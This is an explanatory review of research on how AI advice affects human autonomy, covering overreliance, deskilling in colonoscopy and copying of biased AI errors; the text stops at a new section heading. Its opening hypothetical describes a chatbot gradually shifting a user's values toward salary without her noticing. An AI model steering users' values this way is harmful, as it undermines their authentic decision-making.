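# How AI advice affects human autonomy through undetected failures and gradual value change

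## What autonomy is and how advice can weaken it

Personal autonomy is the ability to make decisions and act on values that are one's own. People now consult artificial intelligence (AI) systems about diagnoses, parole decisions, job applicants and their private lives, and researchers in philosophy, psychology and computer science study how the advice affects its users' autonomy. An AI adviser here means any AI system whose output a person uses to make a decision that remains formally theirs.

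Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city. She cares most about living near her ageing parents. She pastes in the contract, and the chatbot misreads a clause and wrongly tells her that she can transfer back after a year. The error looks just like the correct statements around it, and she isn't a lawyer, so she signs. This is an undetected failure, meaning bad advice that the user can't readily tell from good advice. The advice led her to act against her values without changing them.

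Suppose instead that every fact in the chatbot's answers is right. Over several weeks, the chatbot keeps bringing up salary and promotion, and she comes to care less about being near her parents without noticing the change. She signs in this case too. This time the decision fits her values, but the problem is how she came to hold them.

### Competence and authenticity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) groups the usual requirements for autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence means having the skills and self-monitoring needed to pursue one's values. Authenticity means that those values are one's own and not the product of distorting influence. A value here is a lasting guiding aim that applies across situations, such as loyalty to family, while an attitude concerns a single issue, such as whether remote work is good.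 The misread contract in one version of the story damages the woman's competence, and the drift towards salary in the other damages her authenticity.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same scheme in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. They add agency, the opportunity and freedom to carry out one's choices, and treat competence as the basis for the other components. They also warn that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for human-AI interaction and very little long-term evidence.

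Autonomy comes in degrees, and a person can have more of it in one part of life than in another. The philosopher David Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, describes it as being part-author of one's own life and applies the idea to single decisions, such as whether to stay in a job or quit. An employer takes away some of that authorship by threatening a worker, closing off the alternatives or misleading the worker about them. The losses of autonomy that matter for AI advice are also mostly confined to particular decisions or parts of life. A wrong answer harms the decision at hand, while a person's skills and values usually change over many uses.

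### Why taking advice is not in itself a loss

A person can rely on an adviser and still be autonomous. Some philosophers hold that an autonomous person must form desires and plans free of constraint by others, but Gerald Dworkin argued in 1988 that this would make autonomy incompatible with loyalty, commitment and love.

*Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* (Brown, 2024) endorses that answer in a discussion of patients and doctors. It adds that people need true beliefs about what they are doing in order to act on their values. A man cannot autonomously choose a vasectomy without knowing that it will make him infertile, though he need not know the biology of sperm production, and he will normally learn this from somebody else. The paper also argues that testimony is a kind of evidence, so a patient who believes a doctor because she has good grounds to think the doctor reliable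 is still forming her beliefs by her own standards.

A person who defers goes further and lets the adviser settle the question. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that even this can follow from governing oneself conscientiously. If I judge carefully that someone is more likely than I am to reach the truth, she argues, their view should replace my own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues for a more limited deference to AI. On this account, a user should by default defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but should hold back or reconsider if the question is outside the field where the system has proved itself, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the system probably did not take into account.

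All of these defences require the person to be able to judge how reliable the adviser is, and Brown says explicitly that this capacity matters for autonomy. The defences also work best where a question has a right answer. An adviser can build up a track record on contract clauses, but it is hard to see what would count as a track record on how much weight this woman should give her parents relative to her salary.

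### Tools that fail visibly and advice that does not

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that AI advice often fails to meet the proviso, and propose designs that would help. They begin with ordinary tools. A digger can see a crack in a shovel, or feel through the handle that something is loose. An MRI scanner is far more complicated, but radiologists learn how scans go wrong. When a patient stops holding their breath too early, the radiologist notices, knows the image will be inaccurate and pauses the scan. Pilots memorise what to do when a particular indicator lights up. Automation can still surprise them, as on the Boeing 737 Max, whose pilots did not know what was failing or how to correct it. Buijsman and colleagues regard that case as support for their view, because people recognised the lack of warning as a serious design error.

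Skilled users of a tool mostly attend to the task and hardly notice the tool until something goes wrong, when they turn their attention to the tool and start checking it. They make this switch in response to a failure indicator, a signal that the system may be wrong in this particular case. Most AI advisers don't provide one. Their errors do follow patterns. They become less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, and they pick up correlations that don't hold generally, so an image classifier may mistake another bright yellow object for a banana. But users usually can't tell whether the present case is one of those. They have only a general accuracy figure, which is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer. As a result, some people ignore good advice, while others become over-reliant, following advice when their own judgement or a check would have done better.

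*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) provides a model for calculating how much accuracy the user loses because the indicator is missing. Let θ be the adviser's overall accuracy and *h* the user's own, and assume for simplicity that the user is equally accurate on every case and knows *h*. The best policy is to follow the adviser whenever the chance that it is right, given the confidence it displays, is at least *h*. If the displayed confidence carries no information, that chance is always θ, so the user can only follow always or never, and ends up with the larger of θ and *h*. If the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the user would accept the right ones and use their own judgement for the rest, for an accuracy of θ + (1 − θ)*h*. With an adviser that is right 66% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time, the user's accuracy would be 66% in the first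 case and about 86% in the second.

Li and Steyvers also ran an experiment in which 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation, with an AI's answer and confidence score on the screen. With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, people's accuracy rose from 67% to 78% as the scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Judging dots is very different from deciding about a job, but this is the comparison relevant to the argument, because only the confidence scores improved.

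Chatbots readily hedge and will state a percentage on request, so Lange's claim that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt is too strong for them. But their hedges may mean little. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that, before special training, the stated confidence of ten large language models (the systems behind chatbots) was essentially unrelated to their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. Training helped in all ten, but on questions far from the training material, a model's confidence followed how consistently it gave the same answer, which can still be wrong.

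### Self-monitoring and fluent answers

Failure indicators matter because people guide their thinking partly by feel. Metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own mental activity, gives people a rough sense of how hard a task is, how long it will take and whether they are on track. They slow down and look again when they feel doubt, and carry on when the task feels easy. Buijsman and colleagues count this self-monitoring as part of competence, because people whose certainty doesn't match their actual performance cannot tell whether their decisions are serving their aims.

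How easy an answer is to understand is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In 2005 the psychologists Koriat and Bjork found that people are strongly overconfident when material feels fluent, and *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) applies this result to AI tutors. A chatbot gives wrong answers as quickly as right ones, and in equally well-formed sentences, so the reader has none of the difficulty that would normally prompt them to check. The literature gathered in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that novices are especially likely to accept such answers without checking them.

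People can learn from experience how far to trust some machines. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-enabled washing machine that keeps underestimating how long it will take. Its owner compares the prediction with the clock and learns to discount it. This is harder with a chatbot, because its reliability varies with the query and users seldom check its answers. The paper cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source.

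It is less clear whether AI use damages self-monitoring. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that participants said they would use AI on 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%, and it found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. People evidently misjudge how much they rely on AI. But in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and those who had worked with AI were not significantly more or less accurate than those who had not. All the groups slightly underestimated their scores. This result concerns how well people judge their own ability and may not apply to how well they judge an AI's answers.

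### Fading skills and the calculator objection

AI advice can also cause deskilling, in which people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because AI does the work. Buijsman and colleagues cite auditors who had worked mainly with audit-support systems and were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience. They also cite students who reviewed one another's work with an AI tool and wrote shorter, more generic comments once the tool was gone. The researchers concede that the student example shows dependence more than lost skill.

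This worry is older than present-day AI. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people whose routine work has been automated are badly prepared to step in when they must. AI advice adds a further problem because, where failure indicators are missing, users rely mainly on their own expertise to catch bad answers, and deskilling reduces that expertise.

One objection is that people regularly lose skills to tools, often without being worse off. Calculators have weakened mental arithmetic, and this is rarely a problem. Buijsman and colleagues agree, and add that a programmer who can no longer code as well alone may have lost nothing important if the work done with AI is better. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, similarly holds that losing a skill disempowers someone only if the skill is integral to perceiving their situation accurately,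 forming authentic value judgements or acting on their values. Long division is seldom integral in this way, but the ability to tell whether advice serves one's aims is.

Buijsman and colleagues reply that calculators are far more reliable than AI systems and that calculators' serious failures are easier to spot. The second claim needs qualifying. In *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019), students used an on-screen calculator programmed to return wrong answers. One problem was to subtract 1942 from 1994, which half the students saw as plain subtraction and half as a question about a grandmother's age. When the calculator showed 60 instead of 52, only 20 of the 94 students who used it on that problem overrode the answer or rechecked their keystrokes. In a second experiment, the error was large enough to make the grandmother about 114, and 34 of 87 users still did neither.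 In both experiments, students with better number skills were more likely to notice the error.

So calculator errors are not especially visible. People are protected mainly because a working calculator hardly ever makes an error. Having learned arithmetic first also protects them to some extent, which is why Buijsman and colleagues want people to acquire basic skills before handing the work over.

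How reliable AI advice is depends on the system, the task and the date. As AI advisers improve, more of their work will resemble the calculator case, at least where someone can check answers against a known result. But errors don't become easier to catch as they become rarer. Buijsman and colleagues note that people struggle to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

### Values that shift unseen

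Finally, Buijsman and colleagues argue that repeated use can pass an AI system's biases and priorities on to users without their noticing, and that this makes the resulting values inauthentic. They rely on the view that a person must at least be able to become aware of a change in order to judge whether it fits who they are. They think such changes are harder to repair than lost competence, because people can more easily detect a gap in their skills, and removing the AI system may sometimes be enough to close it. Someone whose values have shifted has competing sets of values and no obvious way to tell which is authentic.

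That may be too hopeful about skills. According to *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind in organisations, human capacity does not return just because the system has gone; by then the organisation may be short of skilled staff and their unwritten knowledge.

It is also the step with the least evidence. Buijsman and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Vicente and Matute had people classify medical images with help from a biased AI. The participants went on making more errors after the help stopped. They had carried over a habit of judgement, which can happen without any change in what a person cares about. Another cited experiment, with a biased writing assistant, found a shift in opinions on a single issue, social media. Neither experiment measured a value in the sense of a lasting aim that applies across situations, and Buijsman and colleagues say only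 that they "postulate" a cumulative change of values from emerging evidence.

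## Wrong advice when people could have said they did not know

There is much more evidence about undetected failures than about gradual changes in values. Some of it comes from experiments in which people could answer "I don't know". That answer is useful because people who know they are unsure can still check before they decide. The woman with the job offer got a confident wrong answer about whether she could transfer back after a year, so she saw no reason to check. If she had been unsure, she might have asked a lawyer or the employer.

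Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to decline to answer a question. They ran five online experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. They chose six questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, because following good advice is sensible and would have made the results hard to interpret. All six were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers reasoned that such details rarely appear in online text, which is most of what language models learn from. The model made up plausible answers. In its recorded replies, Monica drives a Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo or a vintage Fiat 600, but in the film she drives a Toyota.

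### Five experiments with film questions

In Study 1a, 314 people answered questions either alone or with the option of sending each one to the AI. The researchers counted blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as declining, but counted a hesitant "green?" as an answer. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b (310 people) showed anyone who asked one of three recorded replies to that question, chosen at random.

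Wrong answers were not penalized in either experiment. In Study 2 (812 people), some participants therefore earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money for declining to answer. All participants also rated their confidence. Study 3 (843 people) kept the payment rule on screen at every question and dropped the confidence ratings, in case the ratings had encouraged guessing. In Study 4 (853 people), the AI's reply appeared automatically beside every question, much as AI summaries now appear in search engines.

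| Study | AI advice | Pay for accuracy | Declined: without AI / with AI | Right: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | live, on request | no | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b | recorded, on request | no | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2 | recorded, on request | no | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2 | recorded, on request | yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3 | recorded, on request | no | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3 | recorded, on request | yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
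| 4 | recorded, always shown | no | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 4 | recorded, always shown | yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

In every experiment, giving people access to AI almost stopped them from saying they did not know. It made little difference whether they had asked for the advice. Unpaid participants with AI said they did not know 2% of the time in Study 3, where they had to request the advice, and 1% in Study 4, where it was shown automatically.

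Pay had a smaller effect. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that it would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect, but none of the three experiments with pay showed such a weakening. In Study 3, pay raised declining by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, and in Study 2 it had no significant effect on either group. Paid participants asked for advice less often (4.9 times out of six in Study 2, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants), and those with AI gave more right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people keep the ability to judge for themselves but that AI makes them less willing to use it.

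The confidence ratings suggest a somewhat different explanation. In Study 2, average confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 was 30 without AI and 76 with it. When participants were paid for accuracy, the averages were 38 and 74. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so someone who was 74% confident should have answered. These people may have been as willing as ever to admit ignorance, but thought that they now knew the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues favour the idea that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough, but they acknowledge that their data can't separate this from trust in the AI.

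At the average rates in Study 2, a participant would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions with AI and about 7 cents without it under the payment rule. Declining every question would have cost nothing.

The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. Across the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, people were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it, and the researchers infer that some participants gave up answers they knew or could have reached. But the scoring was generous, accepting "a car" for Monica's vehicle and green, brown or blue for the turtle. Some of the right answers people gave without AI were probably lucky guesses, so displaced knowledge may account for only part of the drop. One of the eighteen recorded replies, which gave the turtle's color as green, was also correct by the researchers' answer key.

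### Cognitive surrender

Nearly all the advice about films was wrong, so those experiments can't show whether people tell good advice from bad. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people both kinds. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep reasoning about it.

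Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten. Participants with AI could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

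In the first study, with 359 people in a laboratory, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

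The 79.8% applies only to people who chose to consult the chatbot, and they may have been the ones least able to solve the problem. The accuracy figures avoid this selection bias because they include people who never opened the chatbot, and whether it would be right on a given problem was decided at random. They show that wrong advice left people worse off than no advice.

The second study (485 people) gave some participants 30 seconds per problem. They solved fewer problems, but the time limit did not reliably change how selectively they followed the chatbot. The third (450 people) offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. This group overrode 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were more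 selective and not just more suspicious. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the problems on which the chatbot was wrong, against 64.2% on a problem they had to do without it. Because the study combined pay with feedback, we can't tell which of them helped.

Across all three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, replaced it with the right answer 19.7% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

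### Why reasonable deference lets errors through

Shaw and Nave say that surrender "is not inherently irrational", because the AI may be better at the task. A worked example shows how deferring can be the best policy and still offer no protection against errors.

Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time and a user 70% of the time, independently of each other. As in Li and Steyvers's model, a user with no indication of when the advice is wrong does best by always following it. The user is then right 90% of the time but adopts all of the adviser's errors. General distrust would lower the user's accuracy. If the user rejected a random half of the advice and relied on their own answers instead, they would be right 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 80% of the time.

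Now suppose the user overrides half of the wrong answers and only 5% of the right ones. There are three ways to end up right:

- The advice is right and the user accepts it: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.
- The advice is right and the user overrides it, but their own answer is right too: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.0315.
- The advice is wrong and the user overrides it with a right answer: 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.035.

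The total is about 92%. This user is only 2 points more accurate than the adviser or a person who always follows it, and a slightly less selective user would lose that advantage. As before, let θ be the adviser's accuracy and *h* the user's own. Let *w* be the share of wrong advice that the user overrides, and *r* the share of right advice that the user overrides. Compared with always following, overriding wrong advice raises accuracy by (1 − θ)*hw*, and overriding right advice lowers it by θ(1 − *h*)*r*. In the example, these are 0.07*w* and 0.27*r*, so overriding improves accuracy only if the user is nearly four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

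The people in Shaw and Nave's first study did not meet this requirement. They overrode 20.2% of wrong advice and 7.3% of right advice, so they were about 2.8 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. At those rates, the user in the example would be right 89.4% of the time, slightly less often than someone who never overrode anything. At the rates of the group with pay and feedback, the user would be right 90.9% of the time. The requirement also gets stricter as advisers improve. With an adviser that was right 99% of the time, the user would have to be more than 42 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

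People can also become more willing to follow advice without getting better at spotting its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants followed it more when they could see that its separate assessments of the photos and the specifications agreed, although it was no more accurate in those cases.

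What would protect the user is discrimination between cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance along these lines, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) shows how to measure the checking of AI work with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. Applied to overriding advice, the two quantities are

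*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*w*) − Φ⁻¹(*r*)  and  *c* = −½[Φ⁻¹(*w*) + Φ⁻¹(*r*)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, is zero for someone who overrides right and wrong advice equally often, and rises as they become more selective. The criterion, *c*, is high for someone who seldom overrides and low for someone who often does. An over-reliant person accepts advice too readily for what is at stake, and a reflexively suspicious person rejects it too readily. Changing *c* can correct either fault, but it doesn't make anyone better at recognising an error.

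The results in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) contrast with those of the chatbot experiments. The paper covers ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks including diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people had already reached their own judgement and the AI disagreed, they rejected wrong advice in 80% of cases and right advice in 66%.

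Both groups were poor at telling good advice from bad, although Berger and colleagues' participants look stubborn and Shaw and Nave's look gullible. The rates that Berger and colleagues report give a *d′* of about 0.4, and those from Shaw and Nave's first study give about 0.6. The groups differ much more in *c*, at about −0.6 and 1.1. The comparison is rough because both sets of rates pool many people and Berger and colleagues' figures cover only disagreements. People can get better at judging advice, at least on short puzzles when someone tells them after each one whether they were right. In Shaw and Nave's third study, *d′* was about 0.3 in the control group and 1.2 in the group with pay and feedback.

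### When the advice is mostly right

These experiments may greatly overstate the harm because the researchers arranged for the AI to fail, whereas most advice in ordinary use is right.

The objection is correct about overall accuracy. People with access to Shaw and Nave's chatbot solved about 51% of the problems, compared with 46% for people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If people kept behaving the same way, a chatbot that was right on only 36% of the problems would leave their accuracy unchanged, and one that was right on 90% would raise it to about 67%.

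The film questions also depended on the choice of model. Marcoccia and colleagues put them to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026. All three failed on the question about Monica's vehicle but were often right on the other five. People who consulted one of those models would probably have done much better than the roughly 27% that participants scored alone, and on most of the questions they would have had good reason to stop saying "I don't know".

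Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether AI advice reduces how often people say they don't know by as much when the AI is usually right. It might, since a good record gives people better grounds for following the AI and fewer mistakes to learn from. But people also ask AI about subjects they know something about, and they may catch more of its errors there.

Some evidence supports the more hopeful possibility. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI systems. Wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from right advice. The people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed also resisted most wrong advice. Both groups had their own answers before they saw the AI's.

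In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the model's answers on 122 low-confidence items raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. People still adopted the wrong answers more than half the time. Their accuracy on those items may have stayed about the same because the items were so hard that many people would have been wrong anyway.

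The film experiments are therefore most informative about people who have no answer of their own, receive a fluent one and can't easily check it. This is common, since people often ask because they don't know. If people followed wrong advice 80% of the time, as in Shaw and Nave's first study, an adviser that was right 90% of the time would still mislead them in about 8 of every 100 consultations. The chatbot that was wrong half the time would mislead them in about 40.

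How much those eight errors matter depends on what the person is deciding. Marcoccia and colleagues never put more than 60 cents at stake, and they leave open whether people would say "I don't know" more often if a wrong answer could cost them much more.

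## Clinicians who work with AI advice and then without it

Wrong answers about films cost people a few cents. Clinicians use AI advice for years, on decisions where a mistake can kill a patient. Researchers can often check those decisions later, because a laboratory examines the tissue a doctor removes and a missed cancer may show up within a year or two. They can also measure how well the doctor works when the AI is off.

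*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. One danger of over-reliance is automation bias, in which a clinician accepts a wrong AI suggestion in a particular case. Another is deskilling, which develops over a longer period and becomes visible when the clinician works without the AI.

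### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer afterwards.

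At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They used it only on some days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

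The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

The doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed at about 0.06, and the doctors found six cancers before the change and eight after it. If they were missing more growths, most of the additional ones were probably small adenomas, although there were too few cancers to conclude much about those.

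With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which is also lower than the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. An earlier randomized trial found that this device raises detection by about a fifth, which would raise 22.4% to 26.9%. So the AI seems to have helped roughly as much as usual, but from a lower starting point. Deskilling would explain the lower starting point, and so would a change in the patients or in the clinics' working conditions.

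### Other explanations

Working conditions changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried because they were busier, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the records lack a reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

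Some of the decline may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two clinics with the highest initial rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points. The other two started at around 22% and fell by less than 4 points each. The five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen male doctors went from 25.2% to the same 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. It seems more likely that a few doctors had unusually high rates that autumn than that AI deskilled women so much more than men. A comparison clinic without AI during the same months would have helped settle this, but the study had none.

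Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost an ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image during AI-assisted colonoscopy. In a letter about the study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov describe such doctors as "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". A doctor might drop this habit of attention within weeks of working without AI.

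In another letter, published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation". The signatories include Stefan Buijsman, lead author of *Autonomy by Design*. They argue that once a tool does a task reliably, doctors practise it less and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading. This account is reasonable, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors got better at anything else.

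In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Later studies that found no loss

Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial that came closer to such a test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

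The six experienced doctors had detection rates of 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that range, so a loss of that size is unlikely among these Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one remains possible.

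Both results can still be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with it and days without it. If AI mainly affects attention, the effect would be strongest during the switching and fade afterwards, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. Pedersen and colleagues' measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which may be most of what the Polish doctors missed.

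The trial is less informative about learners. The less experienced doctors had, on average, 17 more months of experience in the last phase than in the first, and ordinary improvement over that time could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also reports no decline. A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers analysed 4,712 matched examinations from a three-year period. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI system. It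 also says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is wrong because that study included only experienced doctors.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that doctors found significantly more of the larger adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the AI's markings draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. This harm would occur while the AI is on, and the adenoma detection rate would not reveal it. But the study was observational, so the patients in the two sets of rooms may have differed despite the matching.

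*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling in colonoscopy inconsistent. A temporary drop in skill is plausible among experienced doctors who switch between working with and without AI, but there is little evidence of a lasting loss.

There is better experimental evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, though it comes from outside medicine. Lenharo describes a trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learnt, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work. The trial covered a single task, so it can't show how much engineers would learn over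 a career.

### Errors copied from a biased system

A detection rate doesn't show whether clinicians have adopted the AI's mistakes. The psychologists Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient was ill. The instructions gave a simple rule, such as that a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. The supposed AI mislabelled every sample that was 40% dark and 60% light but followed the rule on the rest, so it was right on 50 of 60 samples.

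In the first experiment, 169 students classified the samples with or without this help. Those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. In the second experiment (199 online volunteers), people with the AI misclassified 35% of the critical samples. When they no longer had it, they still misclassified 18%, while people who had never had it misclassified 5%. Those who had used the AI also leaned slightly towards its error on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which it had never given advice.

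The effect was even more persistent in a third experiment (197 people), where the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% after it was removed. People who did the task alone first had an error rate of 7%, but once they got the AI they made as many errors as the others. About four-fifths of the participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

The task required no medical expertise. The instructions gave the rule, and people who worked alone applied it almost perfectly. Vicente and Matute offer two explanations, which the data don't fully separate. Participants may have learned the AI's error as though it were part of the rule, or they may have stopped looking closely and needed time to start again. The results for the evenly mixed samples favour the first explanation.

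The same researchers have since repeated the finding in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Before doing the task, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. With the AI, students told how often it was wrong misclassified 13% of the critical samples, those told how often it was correct misclassified 20%, and those told neither misclassified 29%. When they then worked without it, the rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, but these differences were not statistically significant. The students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they copied its errors more than the other groups did.

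In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases reduced copying. In a third, people who read the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, by another research group, reports a similar effect in several kinds of task, with people becoming more biased after repeatedly using biased AI systems.

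None of these participants were clinicians. An experienced radiologist has seen thousands of real cases and might resist a bias that a student picks up in half an hour. But real cases seldom come with a rule as clear as counting cells, so a clinician would find it harder to notice when the AI was wrong.

### Physicians with faulty advice

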